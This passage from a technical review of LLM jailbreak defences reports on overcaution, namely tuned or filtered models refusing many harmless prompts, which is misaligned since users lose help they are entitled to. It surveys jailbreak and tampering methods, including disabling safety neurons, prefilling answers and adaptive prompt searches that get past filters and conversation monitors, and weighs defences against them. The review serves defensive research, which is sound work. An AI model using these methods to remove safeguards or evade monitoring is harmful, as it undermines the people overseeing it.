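The table below compares them on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. Delay and memory are scaled from 0 for the lowest of the 13 set-ups tested to 100 for the highest. The false positive percentages are estimates, because Wang and colleagues published them on a similar scale, with a highest rate of 22.1%. The estimates assume that the lowest rate was close to zero.

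| Guardrail | Extra delay | Extra memory | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 1 | 0 | about 2% |
| Llama Guard, on prompts | 0 | 28 | about 5% |
| Llama Guard, on answers | 5 | 29 | about 1% |
| WildGuard, on prompts | 12 | 59 | about 12% |
| WildGuard, on answers | 26 | 59 | about 2% |
| SmoothLLM | 18 | 1 | about 11% |
| GuardReasoner, on prompts | 82 | 100 | about 10% |
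| GuardReasoner, on answers | 100 | 100 | about 2% |

GuardReasoner is slow because it writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. When it checked prompts, it had the lowest average attack success rate in the test, 13.5%, compared with 23.7% for Llama-3-8B alone. WildGuard's rate was less than one percentage point higher, at 14.3%, and it added only a small fraction of the delay.

Checking answers takes longer than checking prompts, but it causes far fewer false positives. A question about killing a computer process may look alarming by itself, but the answer makes its meaning obvious. For WildGuard, checking the answer instead of the prompt roughly doubled the delay and cut false positives from about 12% to about 2%.

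A defence that adds little delay can still need a lot of computing. SmoothLLM can process its altered copies of a prompt in parallel, so the user waits about as long as for one copy, but the operator has to run them all. Another guardrail, SelfDefend, has a second language model check the prompt while the protected model answers. This adds almost no delay, but the second model still needs memory and processors.

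Prompt Guard came first in the survey's overall ranking, even though it let through about 60% of the jailbreak attempts. Only two of the five scores averaged in the ranking measure security. The others measure delay, memory and false positives, so a guardrail can come first mainly by being fast, using little memory and rarely blocking harmless prompts. Prompt Guard's estimated false-positive rate of 2% supports the suspicion that something was wrong with the set-up in Mia's test, where it blocked every harmless prompt.

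### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request takes hardly any computing, but the user gets no help. Yeo and colleagues measured such refusals on 250 harmless XSTest prompts, such as "How can I smash my exam next week", where a model might react to the word "smash". They counted refusal phrases, a method better suited to measuring refusals than to judging whether an answer is harmful.

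Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful requests and refusals made the models refuse substantially more of these prompts. So did Intention Analysis, which includes safety reminders, and OpenAI's moderation classifier.

Intent-FT was the only method tested that reduced false refusals on both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. It trains the model to state the purpose of every request, harmful or not, before answering. The training examples for harmless requests don't label the purpose as safe, so the model has fewer chances to mislabel it. Training on harmless examples alone also produced few false refusals but did little to stop jailbreaks.

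These results may also apply to neuron-targeted tuning, because SN-Tune and SafeTuning train on refusals without harmless examples too. They change far fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning, which may limit the damage. But when one of the experts in NeuroBreak's case study gave extra weight to certain safety neurons during tuning, the model rejected substantially more harmless requests. Concentrating on a different subset of those neurons reduced the problem, so the choice of neurons affects over-refusal as well as safety.

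With SafeDecoding, refusals on XSTest rose in Wang, Zhu and Cheng's experiments but fell in Mia's. The fall was only four prompts out of 250, so it could easily be chance.

A defence can also make a model's answers worse without making it refuse. Behrouzi and colleagues found that NeST lowered average accuracy from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K, from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. They call the changes minor and argue that the scores show little over-refusal, since these tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. But a loss of almost five points on ARC seems more than minor, and the averages don't show how many of the wrong answers were refusals.

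Yeo and colleagues found an even larger loss from Self-Reminder, one of the fastest defences, which took only 1% more time per token in Xu's test. It lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 61.8% to 27.7%. ICD lowered it to 34.4%. Neither defence reduced accuracy on easier science or maths questions by more than 0.3 points. The cause is unclear, but these results are a good reason to test any safety reminder on difficult technical work.

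### When does tuning pay for itself?

If a service generates a million 500-token answers a day and a filter adds 5% to the computing, the filter uses as much computing each day as generating 25 million extra tokens.

Now suppose the developers tune the model instead, on 20,000 examples of 300 tokens each, with five passes through the data. That is roughly NeST's recipe, though the length of the examples is a guess. At three times the cost of a forward pass, the tuning costs as much as 90 million tokens. The time it takes to pay for itself is

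$$\frac{3 \times 20{,}000 \times 300 \times 5}{0.05 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 500} = \frac{90 \text{ million}}{25 \text{ million per day}} = 3.6 \text{ days}$$

If freezing the weights saves a third of the training arithmetic, this falls to 2.4 days. The result depends much more on the filter and the amount of traffic:

| Filter's extra computing | A million answers a day | 10,000 answers a day |
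|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 days | about 5 years |
| 5% | 3.6 days | 360 days |
| 24% | 18 hours | 75 days |

The top and bottom rows are close to the overheads of Anthropic's newest and oldest Constitutional Classifiers. A busy service with an expensive filter would recover the cost of tuning within a day. A small service with a cheap filter would probably replace its model long before it recovered that cost.

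Some tuned models still need extra computation for each answer. A model trained with Intent-FT writes a statement of purpose before answering. If that statement averages 25 tokens, it adds 5% to a 500-token answer, the same overhead as the filter in the example. Training takes very little computation by comparison, because Yeo and colleagues used about 600 examples for the open-weight models.

The sum also treats every token as taking the same hardware time. Training handles many tokens at once, while a model generates an answer one token at a time, which often makes poorer use of the hardware. Accounting for this difference would make tuning look even better. However, the sum is a fair comparison only if the filter and the tuning protect the model equally well, and no published comparison supports this.

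### Upkeep

Keeping a defence in use takes updates as well as computing power. When attackers find a new jailbreak, an operator can retrain a filter or lower its threshold without changing the model. If the change blocks too many harmless users, the operator can reverse it just as easily. Updating a tuned model means changing its weights again, and each change could affect its answers to harmless questions.

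A filter that reads text can also protect several models, so developers have to build it only once, though sharing it doesn't reduce the computing for each answer. Developers have to repeat tuning for each model. If the million daily answers came from ten different models, tuning all ten would use as much computing as 900 million tokens, and it would take 36 days to save that much.

Developers can reuse NeST's list of neurons for fine-tuned versions of the same model, which saves some of this work. But a new base model has different neurons, so they have to repeat the search.

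Testing can cost more than training because it requires skilled people to try to break the system. Running 1,000 jailbreak prompts with 500-token answers takes only about half a million tokens, compared with 90 million for training. But Anthropic estimates that the first paid test of its classifiers took the equivalent of more than two years of one person's full-time work. Any serious defence needs this kind of human testing. A tuned model needs it again whenever its weights change, and a filter needs it again when paired with a new model, though the filter's developers can reuse what they know about its weaknesses.

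Filters can also record what they block, an advantage that is hard to quantify. Operators can use this record to spot new attacks or find users who keep trying. A tuned model's refusals look like any other answer in the logs, so to find them the operator would need to search for refusal phrases or run a classifier. This brings back some of the computation that tuning was supposed to avoid.

Many operators don't have a free choice between these defences, because some of them require access that only the model's developer has:

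| Defence | Access needed | When the model changes | When the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Text only | Retest the guard with the new model | Retrain the guard or edit its instructions |
| Perplexity filter | Text only | Usually nothing | Nothing, since it ignores meaning |
| SmoothLLM | Text only, with several queries per prompt | Retest the amount of alteration | Change the model's own refusals |
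| Activation probe | Activations, which usually means having the weights | Train a new probe | Retrain the probe |
| SafeDecoding | Logits (the scores behind the next-token probabilities), plus weights to train the expert | Train a new expert, unless a shared one fits | Retrain the expert |
| Neuron-targeted tuning | Weights and activations | Find the neurons again and retrain them | Retrain the neurons on new examples |

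## Does relying on a few neurons create a weakness?

If a model's refusals depend on a small number of neurons, developers can strengthen them with little training, but anyone who can edit the weights may be able to remove them just as easily. Yiran Zhao and colleagues removed most refusals by switching off less than 1% of the neurons. Several groups, including Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) in *Addition by Subtraction*, have confirmed on many open-weight models that disabling a small part of the network can remove most refusals while leaving other abilities largely intact.

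Chen and colleagues reported a higher figure, about 5%, but they were looking for enough neurons to produce refusal, while Yiran Zhao and colleagues were looking for neurons that refusal requires. The smaller figure matters more for tampering, because a mechanism with many parts still fails if someone removes an essential one.

### Whose models are at risk?

The danger is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download, because someone who uses a model only through a website or programming interface can't edit its neurons. Behrouzi and colleagues exclude attackers with access to the weights, so NeST's low attack success rates apply only to hosted models. A tuned model that people can download might be much less safe.

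Concentrated refusal may also help attackers who can only send prompts. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured activity along a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Six kinds of jailbreak prompt all weakened this activity, by up to 83%. Prompts can apparently suppress the refusal signal without deleting any neurons, so spreading refusal more widely could help protect hosted models.

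When a model's weights are released, spreading refusal across more neurons blocks only one kind of attack. Qi and colleagues undid Llama-2's safety training with six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, and a model with widely spread refusal might be just as easy to retrain. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, and Gao and colleagues did not test fine-tuning attacks on NeuronGuard.

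### Making other neurons learn to refuse

SafeNeuron, a method from Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), freezes the safety neurons during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Anything new that the model learns about refusing therefore has to go into other neurons. (Wei and colleagues froze safety weights for a different reason, to protect them during later fine-tuning.)

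A possible drawback of freezing neurons is that they still affect the model's output. If they already produce a refusal, the other neurons have little left to learn. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko make a similar point when explaining why their method starts by switching off the most important safety neurons.

NeuronGuard also switches neurons off. It trains a linear classifier on each layer's activations, much as NeST does, and picks the 5% of neurons whose activity most strongly indicates a harmful prompt. Each harmful prompt then goes through the model twice, once normally and once with those neurons set to zero. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

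$$L_{\text{safe}} = \mathrm{CE}(y_{\text{ref}},\, p_{\text{on}}) + \mathrm{CE}(y_{\text{ref}},\, p_{\text{off}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{off}} \,\|\, p_{\text{on}})$$

$p_{\text{on}}$ and $p_{\text{off}}$ are the output distributions with the neurons on and off, and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed refusal. CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives that refusal a high probability.

The first loss teaches the intact model to refuse. On its own, it would mostly strengthen the neurons that already produce refusals. The second trains the model to refuse with those neurons turned off, so other neurons have to learn to produce the refusal. The third keeps the model's output distribution similar whether those neurons are on or off.

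As other neurons take over, the original list goes out of date, so NeuronGuard searches again every 200 steps and switches off the new set. Developers use NeuronGuard while training a model for a particular task, and the task and safety gradients often conflict. When they do, NeuronGuard chooses one of the two at random and removes the part that opposes the other.

Gao and colleagues then disabled safety neurons in the finished models and sent them harmful requests without a jailbreak. The table shows how often the models complied after fine-tuning on film reviews:

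| Defence | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Falcon3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 83% | 81% |
| Perplexity filter | 64% | 57% | 71% |
| LED | 49% | 42% | 57% |
| SafeNeuron | 22% | 21% | 28% |
| NeuronGuard | 4% | 2% | 2% |

NeuronGuard, which also did best against jailbreak prompts, does much better than the other defences in this test. The test favours it somewhat, because the test uses the same kind of classifier to locate safety neurons that NeuronGuard uses in training. The perplexity filter's figures mean little, since a person who can edit the weights can also run the model without the filter.

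To find out whether the repeated searches matter, Gao and colleagues replaced them with SafeNeuron's single search. The rate on Llama rose from 4% to 29%, but this changed how they chose the neurons as well as how often they searched. When they kept NeuronGuard's own search but ran it every 800 steps, the rate rose to 26%, so frequency does seem to matter. Searching every 50 steps lowered the rate to 1%, but training took three times as long and accuracy on film reviews fell from 93% to 88%.

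The reason the method works is less clear. Training on refusals alone left a rate of 71%. Adding the step that switches neurons off, without the third loss, gave 78%. If switching neurons off were enough to move refusal elsewhere, this second version should have done much better than the first. With all three losses but no correction for conflicting gradients, the rate was 80%, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 59%, not far above guessing.

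Addition by Subtraction has better controls. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko switch off the strongest safety neurons at the start of preference training, add more every 200 steps until all of them are off, and restore them at the end. They scored the harmfulness of answers after tampering from 0 to 1. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training | Harm score after tampering |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
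| Preference training only | 0.52 |
| With random neurons switched off | 0.50 |
| With safety neurons switched off | 0.23 |

Switching off random neurons was hardly better than preference training alone, so the choice of neurons clearly matters for this method.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko searched for safety neurons only before training, and write that further rounds weren't necessary. That is hard to reconcile with Gao's results. In a second tampering test, which chose neurons differently, the scores fell to 0.05 and 0.03 on two models but only to 0.37 and 0.44 on the other two. Another round might have helped with those two.

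### NeuronGuard's theorem

Gao and colleagues also prove that NeuronGuard lowers an upper bound on the attack success rate. Suppose a layer has *s* safety neurons, an attacker can exploit each one with probability α, and NeuronGuard's search covers a share ρ of them. The chance of exploiting at least one neuron falls from

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{s} \quad\text{to}\quad 1-(1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s}$$

With 100 neurons, α = 5% and ρ = 80%, it falls from 99.4% to 64.2%. The proof needs five assumptions:

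- A linear classifier can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well, and the search covers at least some minimum share of the true safety neurons.
- The attacker makes limited changes to safety neurons only, and can't use the ones that NeuronGuard switched off.
- A small change in the activations causes at most a proportionate change in the output scores.
- Switching the neurons off changes the output distribution only slightly. In the example above, the average KL divergence could be at most about 0.06.
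- The attacker's chances of exploiting different neurons are independent.

The assumptions about the classifier's accuracy and the KL divergence are reasonable because developers can measure both. The assumption that neurons are independent is much harder to justify, because neurons work together. NeST groups safety neurons because many of them respond to the same prompts. If one weakness exposed all the neurons at once, the attacker's chance would be 5% whether there were 100 neurons or 20, so the extra neurons would add no protection.

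The proof also counts exploiting a single neuron as a successful attack. Under that rule, a model with more safety neurons is easier to attack, which contradicts the reason for spreading refusal across neurons. Elsewhere in the paper, Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker has to remove refusal from every redundant place. That is more plausible, but it needs a different formula. If an attacker had to defeat *n* independent mechanisms, the chance of success would be αⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows.

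The second assumption has the most serious problem. NeuronGuard switches neurons off only during training, so in the finished model they are on again and an attacker can edit them. Training may have made the model depend on them less, but the theorem assumes this instead of proving it, so the case for NeuronGuard rests on its experiments.

### Several independent refusal signals

Coalson and Hong use an engineering distinction between locks that open when the power fails (fail-open) and locks that stay shut (fail-closed). They argue that ordinary language models fail open, because blocking just one direction is often enough to stop a model from refusing, even though refusal involves several internal signals.

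Their training method finds a direction that refusal depends on, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It then finds another direction, blocks both, and continues for ten rounds. On harmless prompts, it blocks nothing and trains the model to stay close to its original output distribution.

For Llama-3-8B, blocking all ten directions after training raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When Coalson and Hong instead blocked one direction at a time during training, blocking all ten afterwards raised the rate to 97%. Both versions of the model had learned several refusal signals, but only the first could still refuse when those signals were blocked.

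The 1% figure overstates the model's robustness, because the model was trained to refuse with exactly those directions blocked. When the researchers found a new direction in the finished model and blocked it, attacks succeeded 17% of the time, still far below the original model's 93%. Five of the ten directions were almost inactive on harmful prompts, so the model may have fewer than ten working signals.

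Fail-closed training also helped protect models against attacks that disable neurons. On three of the four original models tested, disabling safety neurons could raise the attack success rate to at least 85% while lowering accuracy on general tests by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, reaching 85% lowered accuracy by about 19%. Coalson and Hong judged the answers by their opening phrases, so some that counted as successful attacks may be nonsense from a damaged model. If so, the protection is stronger than measured.

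Across six kinds of jailbreak prompt and five models, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average after fail-closed training, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% after four other training defences. The difference between fail-closed training and the best of the other four wasn't statistically significant. Fail-closed training also made some models more cautious. For example, Llama-2 answered 46% of a small sample of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 72%.

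Prefilling exposed a bigger weakness in the fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B, which continued prefilled harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time. Anyone running a downloaded model can prefill its answers without changing any neurons, so spreading refusal does not make the released weights of Llama-3-8B safe.

### Does ordinary fine-tuning concentrate refusal?

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models in three ways: standard fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning with written reasoning added before each safety decision, and ORPO, a form of preference training. They then measured how strongly different feed-forward blocks and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) affected refusal.

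This depends on both the model and the training method. In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head had the largest effect after standard fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, one feed-forward block dominated, while ORPO spread the effect more widely. In Gemma-2-9B, standard fine-tuning and ORPO both spread the effect evenly, but training with reasoning did not.

Spreading refusal evenly across a model doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Disguised prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded 44.2% of the time on Gemma after standard fine-tuning and 3.4% after ORPO, although refusal was evenly spread in both. The ORPO models also had different training data, which could account for part of that gap. The measurements cover whole blocks and heads, so refusal could still depend on a few neurons even where it appears evenly spread.

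Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods manages to spread refusal widely across the model, preserve capability and let developers correct refusal with small edits. Neuron-targeted tuning relies on small edits having a large effect, so making a model harder to tamper with may also make it harder for developers to update this way.

### Does tuning the safety neurons make the problem worse?

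SafeTuning strengthens refusal only through the neurons it selects, so their effect on refusal should grow. In that sense, it probably concentrates refusal more in those neurons.

However, if an attacker disables all of those neurons, the tuned model is no less safe than the original would be under the same attack. SafeTuning leaves every other weight unchanged, so disabling the neurons removes the effect of tuning and gives exactly the same network in both cases. This is also true of SN-Tune and NeST. If the attacker misses some of the neurons, tuning might even help, because the ones that remain may be strong enough to produce a refusal.

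The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training. In Gao's tests on Llama, refusal training alone cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts by about two-thirds, but that of tampering only from 89% to 71%. That training could change weights throughout the model, so SafeTuning, which relies on a few neurons, might offer less protection against tampering.

A low success rate for jailbreak prompts is weak evidence that a model also resists tampering. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's tests on Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers did slightly better than Addition by Subtraction against jailbreak prompts, but one form of tampering still produced a harm score of 0.79, close to the undefended model's 0.84. Another form produced only 0.16, so a single tampering test can also mislead.

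Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how SafeTuning, SN-Tune or NeST changes the extent to which refusal depends on a few neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko don't measure this directly for their own method either, because current searches miss some safety neurons and wrongly include others. Coalson and Hong's comparison of refusals lost with accuracy lost is a practical substitute. Applying it to the same model before and after SafeTuning would show whether the tuning makes refusal easier to remove.

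## Do the results hold against an attacker who adapts, and does combining defences help?

Most attackers can't edit a model's neurons, but anyone can reword a failed prompt and try again. Most published comparisons use static attacks, which don't adapt in this way. A low attack success rate then shows that the defence stops those particular prompts. Because the prompts weren't written to get past that defence, the rate is a poor guide to how hard it would be to find prompts that do.

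Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the difference on Vicuna, using the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. In the fixed test, they added the same ready-made suffix to every request. In the adaptive test, an automated search looked for a new prompt for each request, and took the particular defence into account wherever their budget allowed. These are the attack success rates:

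| Defence | Fixed suffix | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% |
| Perplexity-style filter | 0% | 72% |
| Voting over altered prompts, as in SmoothLLM | 5% | 65% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 13% | 75% |
| Activation probe, middle layer | 29% | 73% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% |

The perplexity-style filter looks as good as the guard model against the fixed suffix, but it is almost useless against the adaptive search. The undefended rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so only the guard model and the voting defence clearly helped.

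Even the guard model's 3% applies only to that search. A different automated attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time, although it succeeded far less often overall. Results against "adaptive" attacks therefore depend on which attack the researchers adapted and how much effort they put into it.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks beat 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences and 100% of the time against circuit breakers.

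### Smoothing and other defences that act on the prompt

Lin and colleagues tested their own defence, DR-Smoothing, and several competitors against an adaptive attack by running PAIR directly against each defended model. The table shows PAIR's success rate in percent, first with prompts made against the undefended model and then with the adaptive version. SemanticSmooth is another voting defence, which paraphrases the prompt instead of changing characters.

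| Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-Check | 6 → 12 | 2 → 2 | 6 → 6 | 8 → 10 |
| SmoothLLM | 52 → 60 | 6 → 8 | 24 → 28 | 34 → 40 |
| SemanticSmooth | 22 → 28 | 4 → 4 | 14 → 16 | 24 → 22 |
| DR-Smoothing | 20 → 22 | 2 → 2 | 10 → 12 | 12 → 16 |

Every figure is a multiple of 2, which suggests that Lin and colleagues used 50 requests. If so, the largest increase in the table is four requests, and most are one or two.

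Such small increases could mean that the defences are robust, or that the attack didn't adapt very much. Lin and colleagues adapted only PAIR, because DR-Smoothing isn't differentiable and attacks like GCG need gradients. A determined attacker would be less limited than this test was. Alotaibi and Ahmed's result for voting, 65% compared with 74% undefended, makes the second explanation more likely for SmoothLLM, though they used only four altered copies per prompt. Erase-and-Check did best in the adaptive test, but it made the models much worse at following harmless instructions.

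*Breaking the Assumptions* audits six defences using fixed prompts rather than an adaptive attacker. It is still relevant here because it tests whether the assumptions behind the defences hold for jailbreaks in ordinary language. For each defence, the researchers wrote down the assumption it relies on and predicted the results they would see if that assumption were false. They then ran 100 single-message jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

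Erase-and-Check, for example, deletes text from the end of a prompt and checks what remains. It assumes that a short string at the end disguises the request. The researchers predicted that deleting more text would make no difference if this assumption were false, and the attack success rate was 13.16% whether they deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

With no defence, the average attack success rate over the six models was 13.3%. Across the five defences for single messages, it ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so these averages come almost entirely from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

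In 11 of the 30 model-defence pairings, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. These increases cannot all be attributed to the defences.

Five of the 11 increases involve Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which can only block a prompt or let it through, so those increases must come from random variation or from the way the test was set up. The largest increase was for SmoothLLM on Phi-4, from 24% to 38%, with a *p*-value of about 0.03, but one result like that isn't surprising among 30 comparisons. The audit is good evidence that these defences do little against fluent jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

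The researchers tested the sixth defence, a monitor that reads the whole conversation, against attacks spread over four messages. Of 6,000 conversations, 42.1% ended in a jailbreak. The monitor flagged 12% of those and 15% of the others, so flagging conversations at random would have worked about as well. The published design didn't specify the monitor's decision rule, so the researchers supplied their own, and the original monitor may do better. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every jailbreak sent as a single message, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations.

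Wang and colleagues found much the same with X-Teaming, an adaptive attack that also uses several messages. It succeeded against undefended Llama-3-8B 91% of the time, and still succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 guardrail set-ups.

### Detectors that read activations

JBShield checks a model's activations for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its developers tested it against adapted attacks and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a better adaptive attack that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five set-ups. That average excludes requests for which the attack failed to produce a prompt, and counting them as failures lowers it to 43%. The attack still succeeded at least 43.6% of the time after they recalibrated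 JBShield with different numbers of examples.

So a defence can pass an adaptive test and still be weak, especially if the people who built it also designed the attack. The same caution applies to Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the replacement that Derya and Sunar propose.

RTV measures how closely the model's activations line up with the refusal direction, at three layers and for each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers for each prompt. RTV then calculates how far they are from the typical values for harmless prompts, $d_+$, and for plain harmful prompts, $d_-$, and keeps the smaller distance:

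$$M(x) = \min\big(d_+(x),\, d_-(x)\big)$$

RTV flags the prompt if *M* is above a threshold, because a jailbreak is expected to resemble neither group. A plain harmful request usually passes because it resembles other harmful requests, so RTV relies on the model to refuse it.

RTV flagged all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had made to attack JBShield. They then designed attacks against RTV itself, assuming an attacker who knew everything about it. The best one succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps. That rate comes from only 100 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, and all the tests used one model.

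More worryingly, RTV flagged only 58% of ordinary PAIR prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield. The model would refuse some of the prompts that RTV missed, but 7% is probably not the worst case.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results also suggest that activation-based detectors can fail against adapted prompts. On Vicuna, their probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the adapted prompts. On Llama-2, it blocked 94% of the plain requests and 49% of the adapted prompts, so how well this kind of probe holds up can depend on the model.

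### Decoding defences and neuron-targeted tuning

SafeDecoding made almost no difference in at least one test aimed at its weak point, in which the attacker wrote the start of the answer. Anthropic has tested its classifiers much harder, by paying people to break them.

There is less evidence that neuron-targeted tuning holds up against an attacker who adapts. Chongwen Zhao and colleagues report no attack designed against SafeTuning. Behrouzi and colleagues tested NeST on prompts from existing collections, so its average attack success rate of 1.1% applies only to those prompts. An attacker who studied the tuned model might do much better.

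Circuit breakers, which also change the model's weights, are a discouraging precedent. They did well on chat models in Yiran Zhao's tests, but Derya and Sunar note that Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% attack success rate against both released circuit-breaker models, using an attack that needs access to the model's internals. SafeTuning and NeST work differently, so they may not fail in the same way, but low attack success rates on fixed prompts are no reason to expect them to withstand an attacker who adapts.

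### When are two defences better than one?

If attackers can beat most defences one at a time, developers might combine several. Suppose two defences each let 10% of attacks through. If they fail independently, only 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks pass both. If the same prompts defeat both, 10% still get through.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for the share of attacks that pass both defences:

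$$P(\text{both}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of attacks that pass each defence alone, $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how much each defence's results vary from one attack to the next, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each defence alone lets through 10% of attacks and the correlation is 0.5, 5.5% of attacks pass both, so adding the second defence helps half as much as it would if failures were independent.

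They tried to measure this correlation for seven defences on Vicuna. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, partly because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, whatever the defence. Two runs of the same attack with no defence had a correlation of 0.62. After they adjusted for how easy each request was to jailbreak, the average correlation between defences fell from 0.59 to 0.17, which looks better for combinations.

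These correlations show whether two defences fail on the same requests, but the formula depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. The search made a different prompt for each defence, and a prompt that beats one might not beat the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked defences in combination. In every comparison precise enough to be useful, more attacks succeeded than they had predicted from testing the defences separately.

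False refusals also increase when defences are combined. All seven defences together refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate tests. Test sets like this one contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but few developers would accept anything close to 83%.

A more varied set of defences might do better. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) points out that only one of the seven defences in what seems to be an earlier version of this experiment was a language-model judge, and none was a set of hand-written rules.

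Wang and colleagues promise advice on combining guardrails, but their experiments test each guardrail on its own. Their figures still allow a rough check of how well a filter combines with the model's own refusals. Llama-3-8B alone failed on 23.7% of jailbreak attempts, and the GuardReasoner filter missed 28.0% of them when it checked prompts. If the two failed independently, 6.6% of attempts would succeed, but the measured rate was 13.5%.

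Doing the multiplication separately for each of the nine attacks and then averaging gives 12.4%, which removes most of that gap. Within a single type of attack, the filter and the model failed almost independently, but they were weak against the same types. X-Teaming, for example, succeeded against the model alone 91% of the time and against the two together 92%. An attacker can choose the type of attack, so an average over many types makes a combination look safer than it is.

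### A layered defence under repeated attack

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested a combination of defences. In their first design, a classifier switched on the protection only for requests that looked risky. It classified 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that design.

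They dropped the classifier and applied the final version to every request. It marks the user's message as data rather than instructions (a method called spotlighting) and adds a safety reminder. After answering, the model checks its own answer in a new conversation and replaces it with a refusal if it seems harmful.

The table compares one fixed prompt per request with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts. The 300 requests came from HarmBench, a public collection.

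| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence did best throughout, although its lead over Self-Reminder on Llama after ten attempts could be due to chance. Two simpler defences, Self-Reminder and spotlighting, looked equally good on Llama in the fixed test, but after ten attempts spotlighting had failed on almost twice as many requests as Self-Reminder.

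Most of the increase came from having more attempts rather than from learning about the defence. On a sample of 100 requests, the attacker beat the layered defence on Qwen 48 times when it could read the model's replies and 41 times when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The attacker didn't know which defence it faced, and one that did might succeed more than 45.0% of the time.

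The answer check provided most of the benefit of combining defences. On Qwen's fixed test, spotlighting and the reminder together let through 18.3% of requests, only two points less than spotlighting alone, and adding the check reduced this to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that defences acting on the prompt tend to fail together, because 73% of the requests that beat spotlighting on Qwen also beat Self-Reminder. But Self-Reminder failed on 60.3% of all requests, so the overlap would be about 60% even if the two defences failed independently, and the correlation between their failures is only about 0.3. The small gain from adding the reminder to spotlighting is better evidence for their argument.

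The layered defence also raised false refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The answer check caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. An answer check without the changes to the prompt might keep much of the protection with fewer false refusals, but Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test one.

### Would neuron tuning and an output filter fail on different prompts?

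Neuron-targeted tuning and an output filter seem well suited to each other, because tuning changes what the model writes and the filter checks that output. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether they fail on the same prompts. None of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven defences involves tuning, and Bayoumi and colleagues used only methods that do not change the model's weights.

Whether a filter would catch the prompts that NeST misses probably depends on how similar the two defences are. A filter that reads activations with a probe like the one NeST uses to choose neurons could easily miss them too. A guard model that reads only the finished answer has less in common with NeST, so it should miss fewer of the same prompts.

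Tuning also changes which answers reach the filter. Suppose a filter misses 10% of the original model's harmful answers, and tuning then stops 90% of attacks. If the filter still missed 10% of the rest, 1% of attacks would succeed. But tuning may mostly stop the obvious cases and leave answers whose harm is harder to recognise. If the filter missed 30% of those, 3% of attacks would succeed. Developers would therefore have to measure the filter's miss rate again on the tuned model's answers.
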